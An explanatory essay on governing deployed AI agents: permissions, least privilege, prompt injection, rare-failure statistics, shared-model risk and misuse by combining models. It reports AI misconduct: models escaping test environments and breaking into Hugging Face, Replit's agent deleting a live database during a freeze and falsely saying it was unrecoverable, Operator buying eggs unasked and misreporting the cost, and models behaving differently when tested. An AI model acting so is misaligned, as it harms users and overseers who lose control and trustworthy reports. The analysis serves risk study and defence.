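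Some control over the context remains after an open model is released. A hospital that runs the model on its own servers controls what it can access and which staff use it. A cloud company that hosts the model may be able to monitor requests, and Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. These controls don't cover a malicious user with a private copy. But that user may still need DNA synthesis, specialised equipment and controlled materials, which *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* argues governments can regulate whether models are open or closed.

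The state of those outside defences ought to affect the decision to publish. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* predicts many deaths if developers openly release models able to give substantial help with bioweapons under present conditions, and suggests that much better screening of DNA orders could reduce the risk. The same model with the same test score might be acceptable to publish if defences were better. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related comparison using marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that from existing models and other technology. With a larger group of researchers, they judged this risk low for automated discovery of software flaws and substantial for non-consensual intimate images. The judgement about software flaws dates from 2024 and should not be applied to a model as capable as Astra.

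### Harm before any public release

The decision to release a system comes too late to prevent some harms. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, criticises policies under which a developer builds a system, tests it and then deploys it, because they assume it can hurt the public only once it is deployed. That is true of a car with a faulty brake line, but he argues that an advanced AI system might get out of its test environment by exploiting a flaw or manipulating the people who work on it. He also doubts that the tests are reliable, and cites a simulated robot that learned to hold its hand between an object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the object.

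METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made a similar case in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). It warned that agents in internal use could sabotage research, copy their own weights out of the company or win over human supporters, and that testing before public release does not catch this. Harm before release is no longer hypothetical, because an unreleased OpenAI model has since broken into Hugging Face.

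This is a strong objection to examining a model only at release, but a weaker one to the claim that risk depends on context, because a test environment and an internal coding tool are also contexts, with their own affordances and permissions. Anthropic's risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview considers the model's greater skill at software engineering and cyberattacks, but also its context, including that people use it more autonomously than any earlier model and that the company has improved its monitoring. Anthropic also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes during development. It did not think they posed significant safety risks at this level of capability, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

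Korzekwa raises a harder problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay treats context mainly as something people arrange. He fears a system that seeks more influence than anyone has granted it. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, likewise urge policymakers to consider Mythos a possible loss-of-control problem as well as a tool for misuse. If a model can work around restrictions, it may obtain affordances that its deployer never gave it, and its context then depends partly on its abilities. A deployer who relies on a locked-down environment therefore needs capability testing to learn whether the model could break out.

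## Permissions and tools: what an agent is allowed to reach

An AI agent is a system that acts through tools, for example by running code, sending messages or operating a web browser. A deployer controls an agent largely by choosing its tools and what it may do with them, and can change these choices in minutes.

### From ability to action

Suppose an office wants an agent to pay a supplier's invoice. The model must be able to read the invoice and fill in a payment form, the agent must be connected to the office's bank, and the bank must accept the agent's payment orders. If any of these is missing, the agent cannot pay the invoice, but what happens instead depends on which one is missing.

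If a model cannot make a payment at all, nothing happens, but if it is partly able to, it may pay the wrong account. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that Operator, an agent that uses a web browser through screenshots, often misread random-looking strings such as Bitcoin wallet addresses. A model that does badly on a capability test can therefore be more dangerous when handling payments than one that does well.

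If the agent has no bank connection, an employee has to make the payment, and if it lacks only the permission, someone has to approve the payment, as with the email assistant's drafts. Either way, a person has a chance to notice a mistake.

Withholding a tool from an agent works only if the agent has no other way to do the same thing. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser with the user's login, or by running code with an access token. An office that disconnects the payment tool but leaves the agent a browser with the bank login has not prevented payments. Some permissions also allow an agent to gain others. Stix and colleagues point out that an agent that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials could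 allocate itself computing resources or raise its own privileges.

### Apollo's case for starting with access

The Apollo group built its November 2025 framework around deployment context, affordances and permissions because it thought capability thresholds could not yet guide efforts to prevent loss of control. Stix and colleagues would ideally include capabilities, but they see several obstacles. Researchers disagree about which abilities a system would need to escape control and what those abilities consist of, for instance whether an agent must be able to copy itself before autonomous replication and adaptation becomes a loss-of-control risk. Even if researchers agreed on both, nobody knows what level of each ability would be too high. The thresholds that companies had set for AI research at the time measured different things. Anthropic's was based on whether a model could do the whole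 job of an entry-level researcher, and Google's on how far a model had already sped up AI development. Several abilities, each below its own threshold, might also cause a loss of control together.

These reasons are stronger for loss of control than for biological weapons, where developers have a clearer idea of the steps an attacker must complete. Even so, access may still be hard to judge.

The Apollo group recommends that whoever approves a deployment first ask whether the setting is high-stakes and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. The group would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards. For each affordance, the deployer should ask whether the task needs it, consider every action it would make possible, and use permissions to block the harmful ones. For each permission, the deployer should grant the minimum the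 task requires and weigh the gain against the loss of human oversight. This minimum-access rule, known in computer security as least privilege, also applies to human employees and ordinary programs. The group also wants deployers to repeat the review at set intervals and whenever the risk changes.

The advice to consider every action a tool allows is feasible for a tool that only reads a calendar, but not for a web browser, which allows an unlimited number of actions. The advice is therefore hardest to follow for the tools that are useful in the most jobs.

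Stix and colleagues concede that restrictions have two longer-term limitations. Restrictions make a system less useful, and the group expects growing economic and strategic pressure to relax them. More advanced systems may also persuade people to grant more access, or get around the restrictions in unforeseen ways. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's models got around restrictions in 2026 by exploiting weaknesses in their own test environment, then broke into Hugging Face. Because of these limitations, the group regards its framework as a way to reduce risk now and in the near future, and calls for monitoring, technical controls and emergency plans as systems improve. It does not estimate how much risk the restrictions would remove.

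### An office assistant, one permission at a time

The medical practice's email assistant shows how the worst outcome grows as a deployer adds access. The model stays the same throughout.

| The assistant may now | New worst outcome | A limit that leaves it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Its summary omits a patient's urgent message, or repeats a fraudster's bank details as a supplier's, and a member of staff relies on it | Access to the shared inbox, without the doctors' own mail |
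| Browse the web | Patients' messages reach a stranger | A short list of approved sites |
| Send mail | False or private messages go out in a doctor's name | Drafts that a person sends, or sending only within the practice |
| Make payments | The practice's money goes to a thief and cannot be recovered | Payments only to existing suppliers, with a daily limit that the bank enforces |

As long as the assistant can only read, a mistake has to pass through a person before it does harm. Browsing gives the assistant a way to send data out, because a browser sends information to the owner of every site it visits, and a form or web address can contain text copied from a patient's message. A practice might allow browsing without much thought because it can look like more reading.

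An agent's permissions matter because of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. A language model receives its user's instructions and the text it is working on in the same form and cannot always tell them apart, so it may follow an order in a web page or email as though the user had given it.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three conditions that together let an attacker steal data this way: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Without private data there is nothing worth stealing, without untrusted content the attacker cannot reach the assistant, and without an outward channel the data stays where it is. The practice's assistant has private data from the first day, and it also reads untrusted content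 because anyone can write to the practice. Browsing gives it a way to communicate with the outside, which completes the combination one step before it can send mail. A practice that reviewed the mail tool and the browser separately could easily find both acceptable.

An attacker needs only part of this combination to get the assistant to transfer money. Untrusted text and permission to make payments are enough, because the attacker does not have to steal any information first.

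Some limits in the table guarantee more than others. If the bank refuses more than $500 a day and someone checks the account every week, the assistant can lose at most $3,500 between checks, however badly the model behaves. In the risk sum, the bank's limit caps $h_i$, the severity of the harm. Nothing similar caps the harm from private mail, since one leak could expose the whole inbox, so the practice has to limit what the assistant can read. Each limit also makes the assistant less useful. A new supplier has to wait until a person approves the first payment, and an assistant that sees only the shared inbox cannot answer a question about a message sent to a doctor.

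### The deleted database and the unrequested eggs

In July 2025 an AI coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a test by Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had put the project under a "code and action freeze", and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data, which he recovered manually. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public incident monitor, describes permanent data loss, but its summary is AI-generated, and the later Fortune article, which includes comments from Lemkin, is the better source.

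When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked. This explanation deserves little weight, since the same model had just misinformed him about the backup. It matters more that the agent could still delete live data during the freeze, which was evidently only an instruction that the software did not enforce. A capability threshold would not have helped, for the same reason as with the misdirected medical letter.

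Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better ways to restore data, and a planning-only mode for the agent. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that the separation would prevent such deletions "categorically". That is believable if the agent has no access to the live database. But somebody must still transfer finished changes to the live database, and the risk returns if an agent with the same freedom does it.

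The Operator purchase of February 2025 did far less damage and involved a less obvious permission. In *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025), Geoffrey Fowler describes asking Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator needed his logins to search grocery delivery services, and those accounts held his saved credit cards, which Fowler writes he didn't think about at the time. Operator bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including a tip and fees, and Fowler learned of the purchase from an alert on his phone. Operator then reported the total as $19.68.

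Fowler wanted to let the agent look at prices, but a shop's login usually covers both looking and buying. To apply least privilege, he would have had to delete his cards from the accounts first. This problem is common because most websites design accounts for one person who is trusted to do everything.

Before releasing Operator, OpenAI rated it "Low" for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, and "Medium" for persuasion, under its safety framework at the time. Operator succeeded 1% of the time on a set of tasks related to biological threats, partly because it could not read long DNA sequences from the screen. These ratings were probably right, but they had no bearing on the risk of letting Operator buy groceries.

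A separate test came much closer to Fowler's experience. OpenAI gave Operator, without its safeguards, 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected users to request. Operator made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse, and the other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. With the safeguards added, across 607 test tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have.

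If errors and missed confirmations were independent, and users caught every error they were asked about, the rate of serious errors would fall to

$$\frac{5}{100} \times \frac{8}{100} = \frac{4}{1000}$$

or about one task in 250. This roughly matches OpenAI's estimate that confirmations cut the risk by about 90%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, however. A model that wrongly believes the user asked for a purchase may also be more likely to think it needs no confirmation, and both things went wrong in Fowler's case. The starting figure is rough as well, because five errors in 100 prompts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

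OpenAI also restricted Operator by context. On sensitive sites such as email services, Operator stopped whenever the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI also trained it to refuse banking transactions, and it refused them in 94% of artificial test cases. After Fowler's purchase, the company promised stricter confirmation requirements, and it added training data on when to confirm and when to refuse when it later moved Operator to a newer model. Replit's separation of databases is a stronger fix because it does not depend on how the model tends to behave. It was also easier to build, since Replit controlled both databases, while OpenAI does not control Instacart's checkout.

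Stix and colleagues classify both cases as "Deviation", their term for events that cause limited harm and are easy to contain, and do not count them as loss of control. The harm stayed limited because of what the agents could reach and what people could undo.

### What agents are allowed to do in practice

Two studies from 2026 measure how much access people give to agents. Stein counted the tools that developers publish, and Anthropic examined what agents did with its models.

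Stein studied tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. He collected 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 from 19,388 public servers, which are small programs that each offer one or more tools. A language model sorted the tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. Fourteen experts checked 100 tools each and agreed with the model on 81%. To estimate use, he matched 3,854 of the servers to download records.

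The share of downloads that went to tools for taking action rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months, and from 21% to 71% among servers from registered companies. General-purpose tools, which give an agent something as open-ended as a browser or a whole computer, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, though this is less certain because the experts agreed with the model's sorting in only 72% of cases. The number of servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

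Most action tools serve medium-stakes jobs, such as administering computer systems, though finance is the main exception. Even in high-stakes occupations, the tools tend to support the less critical tasks. For example, medical tools process images but do not authorise prescriptions.

These figures count the tools developers install, which is an imperfect guide to what agents do because an agent may never use a downloaded tool. Stein also had to count each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so a server with one tool for reading and nine for editing adds mostly to the action share even if its users only read. The data leave out private tools and many of the connections built into products such as ChatGPT, and they overrepresent software developers. The direction of the trend is more reliable than the percentages.

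The growth of general-purpose tools makes least privilege harder to apply. An office can decide once whether an agent may use a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency. But a browser can fetch either a file the agent needs or malware, and a rule for the whole browser cannot allow one and block the other. Stein suggests that future systems could set permissions based on the context of each use, and that developers and regulators could require a person to authenticate consequential actions such as large transfers.

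Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by a model, from customers' systems built on the company's public interface. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to assess the circumstances of each call. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in 73%, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

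The last figure is a small share but amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample. In manual checks, Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its figures for involvement as upper bounds. The figures could also miss some involvement, because a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. Anthropic also cannot tell real actions from simulated ones, and it believes many of the most alarming examples were security tests. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where work is often easy to undo, so the share of irreversible actions could be quite different in sales or finance.

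Humans were involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them.

Anthropic could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, its own coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in. It argues that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

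The interpretation is plausible for software, where a user can test the result and reverse a bad change. It applies less well to payments and email, because interrupting the agent does not help once the money or message has been sent. Anthropic itself notes that software is unusually easy to supervise. The comparison between newer and experienced users also has a weakness, because people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

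Even so, the pattern bears on the first weakness that Stix and colleagues concede. No system had to manipulate these users into granting more access. Many probably found the approvals tedious, and in a later study Anthropic put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week. During the February study, Claude Code required manual approval of each action by default, so users had to choose to give that up. Willison noted in 2026 that Anthropic had since made "auto mode", which does not require approval of each action, the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The February figures therefore probably overstate how often a person now approves what the agent does.

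## How wide use makes rare failures likely

Limits on what an agent may do reduce the harm from each mistake, but the number of mistakes also depends on how often people use the system. A failure too rare for any one customer to notice can happen every day across all customers.

### From a thousand uses to a billion

Let $p$ be the chance that a model fails in a single use, and suppose that one use has no effect on the next. The chance that one use goes well is $1-p$, so the chance that $n$ uses all go well is $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one failure is what remains:

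$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

The expected number of failures is $np$. When $p$ is small, the probability of at least one failure is very close to $1-e^{-np}$, so a model that fails a tenth as often is about as likely to fail at least once if people use it ten times as much. The table uses a failure rate of one in ten million.

| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
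|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 100 | practically certain |

At one query a week each, the 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems would reach a billion in ten days.

Suppose the medical practice's assistant handles 50 messages a day and sends a patient's details to a stranger once in ten million messages. The practice has about a 0.2% chance of such a leak in a year, which it could reasonably ignore. If 100,000 practices use the same assistant, they will have about 180 leaks a year. Nearly every affected practice will see only one leak, so only the software firm or the developer could notice a pattern.

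Which of the two formulas matters more depends on the harm. For misdirected letters, the expected number of failures matters more, because 180 leaks are roughly 180 times as bad as one. For help with a biological weapon, the chance of at least one failure matters more, because a single failure could be catastrophic.

Models that look alike in ordinary tests can also cause very different numbers of failures when widely used. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that one model can have ten times as many expected incidents as another with a comparable benchmark score, because its failure probability is higher. The estimates are based on 9,000 responses per model to 90 prompts, and they depend on how testers define a failure.

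### What a clean test can rule out

A test without failures does not show that $p$ is zero. Testers can ask instead how large $p$ could be before a clean run of $n$ tests would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The limit solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which for a large $n$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ tests with no failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about $3/n$, a result known as the rule of three. After 1,000 tests with no failure, the rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean three million failures in a billion uses. Developers who must meet a required failure rate, as makers of some industrial safety equipment do, can use the same rule to calculate how many tests they need. Showing that a system fails less than once in ten million uses takes about 30 million tests with no failure.

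The rule comes from medicine, where the same problem arises with new operations and drugs. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper for surgeons, quotes the version that the statistician Hanley published in 1983. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, on drug safety, adds that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age. Even a large test may therefore include too few cases from a subgroup to rule out a high failure rate there. If only 20 of 1,000 test conversations involve a child and no failures occur, the failure rate with children could still be as high as about 15%.

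The figure $3/n$ is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. The rule also matters less for an ability that a model clearly lacks. Seeing a model get every step of a weapons task badly wrong is better evidence than seeing it refuse 1,000 times, because a model that has always refused might still comply on the next attempt.

### Forecasting failures that the test did not contain

Few developers could run 30 million tests of every behaviour on every new model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic staff, proposed a way to forecast rare failures from tests too small to show any. The study used Claude models from 2024, so its method is of more lasting interest than its results.

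Jones and colleagues start from the point that a single response reveals little about how often a model will fail. A model asked once how to make a poison gas may refuse, but if testers ask the same question 1,000 times, it may answer twice. Jones and colleagues call the chance of getting such an answer the query's elicitation probability, which here is about 0.2%. Even a small probability is useful to a persistent attacker, since a query that works 1% of the time has a 95% chance of working at least once in 300 attempts.

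They use elicitation probabilities to define three measures of risk in a deployment of $n$ queries.

| Measure | Definition | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among the $n$ queries | The most effective prompt that anyone sends |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries with an elicitation probability above a chosen level, such as 50% | How common reliably harmful prompts are |
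| Aggregate risk | The chance that at least one of the $n$ queries, each answered once, produces the behaviour | Many weak prompts adding up |

If query $i$ has elicitation probability $q_i$, the aggregate risk is $1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-q_i)$, the probability that at least one of the $n$ queries produces a failure. This risk can be high even when every $q_i$ is low.

All three measures depend heavily on the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a small test will probably miss the worst of them. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log q)$, which rises as $q$ rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large and small values, suggests that the highest scores should often follow a simple pattern. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, then among the highest scores

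$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

This is a straight line with a negative slope $a$. The researchers fit it to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to $\psi_n = -(\log n + b)/a$, the score that only one query in $n$ should exceed. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the distribution it is based on.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one test query in 100 works at least once in a million attempts, and one in 1,000 works at least once in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and extending the line means assuming that it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast exponent for the worst query in 100,000 is then about 1.8, so that query should work about 1.7% of the time.

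To check the method, the team generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They split these queries into small test sets and larger sets that stood in for deployment. They compared the forecasts with those of a simpler log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. The errors below are averages in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

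| Forecast | Test queries | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 100 to 1,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 100 to 1,000 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The worst-query forecasts covered simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and 72% of them came within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 86% for forecasts of 90,000 queries made from 900. The average error was still large, at 1.7 powers of ten. The forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must therefore have been out by more than three powers of ten on average, though mostly on very small probabilities. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, against 72% for the baseline. This is an important advantage because underestimates give developers false reassurance.

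The team also generated 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The researchers acknowledge that a multiple-choice answer may not reflect what a model would do in an open-ended task.

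A forecast based on only ten scores can change considerably with the test set. The simulated deployments were also at most a thousand times larger than the tests, far smaller than real deployments, in which models receive billions of queries a day.

The most important limit is the assumption that test queries are a fair sample of what people will ask after deployment. Jones and colleagues hope that past traffic or a small trial release can supply such a sample, but they accept that attackers adapt to a model and that users put more capable models to new uses. If a homework app for children starts running on the tax lawyers' assistant, a forecast from the lawyers' questions no longer applies, even if the line fitted well.

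### Newer methods, and replaying real conversations

The forecast may be wrong even when the test prompts are a representative sample. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the worst-query forecast to toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. They had split the prompts at random into test and deployment sets, so new kinds of users cannot explain the error. One cause they identify is that a small test can miss a rare kind of prompt, which leaves the forecast based only on ordinary ones.

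The proposed remedy is to train the model until its worst failures follow the line. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, and typically by a factor of about three on the toxic prompts. The method is promising, but there is little evidence for it outside simple experiments.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for rare failures in stages. They send a model a batch of prompts, keep those with the worst responses, generate variations on them and repeat with a higher bar. They multiply the shares that pass each stage to get the overall probability. If one prompt in ten passes at each of six stages, the final group represents one prompt in a million. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely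 long answers. Because a mathematical procedure generates the prompts, they warn against reading the results as rates in deployment.

OpenAI instead takes its test queries from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) starts from past ChatGPT conversations with identifying information removed. The team cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the team repeats the check on real traffic to see how accurate the forecast was.

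Across about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 92% of comparable cases. OpenAI's usual test, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 54%. For GPT-5.4, however, the replay was no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. The worst error was in forecasting how often a model would use its browser as a calculator but act as if it had run a search. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, and they attribute most of the error to differences between the replay set-up and the live product.

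Replay also reduces the problem of models behaving differently when they recognise a test. GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of traditional test transcripts as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

Replay can still miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of one million. They set their detection limit for new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, and a failure just below that rate could still happen almost 30,000 times in a billion conversations.

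The main study's replays also left out OpenAI's business accounts, conversations with attached files and all API traffic. The medical assistant runs through an API, so it would have contributed nothing to such a forecast. Before switching models, the software firm could do its own replay of last month's messages through the replacement, as long as the replay could not send real mail.

### When many institutions fail together

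The formula for the probability of at least one failure assumes that failures are independent, but they often are not when many institutions use the same model. Suppose 100 banks each have a fraud-detection system with a 1% chance of failing badly in a given month. On average, one of these systems fails badly each month, whether or not the failures are independent.

| | Separate systems | One shared flaw |
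|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per month | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that any bank fails | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that ten or more fail together | less than one in ten million | 1% |

Sharing a system among 100 banks makes failures less frequent but much larger. If one bank fails, its customers can pay by another route, and regulators can concentrate on that bank. Neither is possible when all 100 fail at once.

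When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows that this can do damage even without a sudden failure. In their hiring example, a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate for any one firm using it alone. If every firm uses the same ranking, they all overlook the same good candidates, whereas independent recruiters would make different mistakes and some would notice those candidates. The result depends on certain conditions, which hold in many standard models.

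*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) examined whether sharing components between systems causes them all to fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably had this effect. The results for shared models were mixed, because much depended on how each user had adapted the model. Two banks that build on the same model may therefore make fewer identical errors than one would expect.

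Using different models may prevent fewer shared failures than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

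Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1% would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the figure does not measure unfair exclusion. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument that monoculture can help applicants on average, because about as many people are hired and those with several offers have more choice.

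Comparing the 60% figure with random guessing does not by itself show that models are more alike than independent judges would be. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any measure of excess agreement depends on how often independent models would be expected to agree, and on which models and questions are compared. Suppose one of three wrong answers is so tempting that 80% of mistaken people choose it, and the other two attract 10% each. Two people answering independently would then choose the same wrong answer 66% of the time when both were mistaken.

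Financial authorities are also concerned about firms relying on the same few providers. In December 2025 the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2025), the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, distinguished this from the use of similar models. Similar models can lead firms to take similar positions and amplify market reactions, while reliance on a few providers can create single points of failure. An outage at one provider can stop firms even if their models differ.

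The European Central Bank returned to the subject in November 2026, in Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the bank found that shared technology could expose institutions to common risks even when they used it for different tasks, such as credit scoring and portfolio management. Reviewing each task separately would miss this risk. A count of users, which some laws use as a trigger, would also miss it, because a model with few direct users may still inform the lending decisions of many banks.

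AI systems of the same type do not always act together. In simulations in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), simpler learning algorithms coordinated closely but were prone to behaviour resembling a bank run. Language models were less prone to runs, but their behaviour was varied and unpredictable. A supervisor who knows only that several banks use language models therefore cannot tell whether the banks will all sell at once without testing their systems under the same market stress.

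## Combinations of models, tools and agents after release

A test of one bank's system cannot show how the systems of many banks will react to one another in a crisis. Tests of single models also miss harmful tasks that require a combination of systems. One model may have the skill for such a task but refuse to help, another may comply but lack the skill, and a third system may have the login that the task requires. Someone who can use all three has everything the task requires, even if each system is below every capability threshold.

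### How the parts add up

Suppose a task has several independent steps, and let $s_{mk}$ be the chance that model $m$ completes step $k$. The model completes the whole task alone with probability $\prod_k s_{mk}$. A person who gives each step to whichever model does it best succeeds with probability

$$\prod_k \max_m s_{mk}$$

Some invented figures show how far apart the two can be.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole task |
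|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 5% | 4% |
| Model B | 20% | 20% | 90% | 4% |
| The better model for each step | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |

A threshold set at a 50% success rate would flag neither model. The formula assumes that somebody can split the task and recombine the results, which many tasks don't allow.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired capable models that refused harmful requests with weaker ones that mostly complied. When the task was to write code with a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither alone exceeded about 3%. Claude 3 Opus never produced anything harmful, so its refusals worked as Anthropic had intended. Combinations also did better than single models at producing hacking scripts, manipulative tweets and explicit images.

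The gain varied between pairs of models. Mixtral 8x7B, another open model, succeeded 25% of the time alone and only 31% with Opus. The exact rates are uncertain because one language model wrote the programming problems and another judged the answers. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt argue that a jump from 3% to 43% is too large for these weaknesses to overturn the main finding, which seems right.

In their results, the choice of partner model also mattered more than the choice of Claude 3 model. With Llama 2 70B as the partner, replacing the weakest Claude 3 model with the strongest, Opus, raised the success rate only from 39% to 43%. With Opus held fixed, replacing Llama 2 13B with the 70B version raised it from 4% to 43%. Anthropic had no control over the partner model, and a developer in its position may finish testing before a stronger partner exists.

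These findings weaken the case for refusals as a safeguard more than the case for capability tests. OpenAI runs its threshold tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses. Such a version of Opus could presumably have written the flawed code without help, so the tests would detect the ability. The company would be mistaken if it then treated reliable refusals as proof that little residual risk remained. The threshold itself is less reliable when the skills are spread across several systems, because no single system then has enough of them to reach it, even without refusals.

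In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues used Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt's experiment as an example of agents pooling different abilities. As far as they knew, security testing of leading models still covered only individual systems. The experiment's success rates are now dated, since they describe models from 2023 and 2024. Success tended to rise as either model in the pair improved, so Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt expected combined misuse to become a larger problem.

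### Raising a model's ability without retraining it

Tools and techniques can add skill in the same way as a second model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed methods that improve a model after its initial training. To compare them, they asked how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with computing power $C$ performs as well with the method as a plain model trained with $C'$, the gain is

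$$\frac{C'}{C}$$

Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, did better on some tests than GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much computing power to train. On those tests, tool use therefore improved the small model's results more than training it with about 20 times as much computing power would have.

| Type of method | Example | Gain on some tests | Main added cost |
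|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | More than 20 | About 0.1% of the original training |
| Prompting | Asking the model to think step by step | More than 9 | Answers take about 10 times the computing power |
| Scaffolding | An agent that divides a task among copies of the model | More than 10 | Answers take about 80 times the computing power |
| Search among solutions | A second model rates 100 attempts and submits the best | More than 26 | Answers take about 200 times the computing power |
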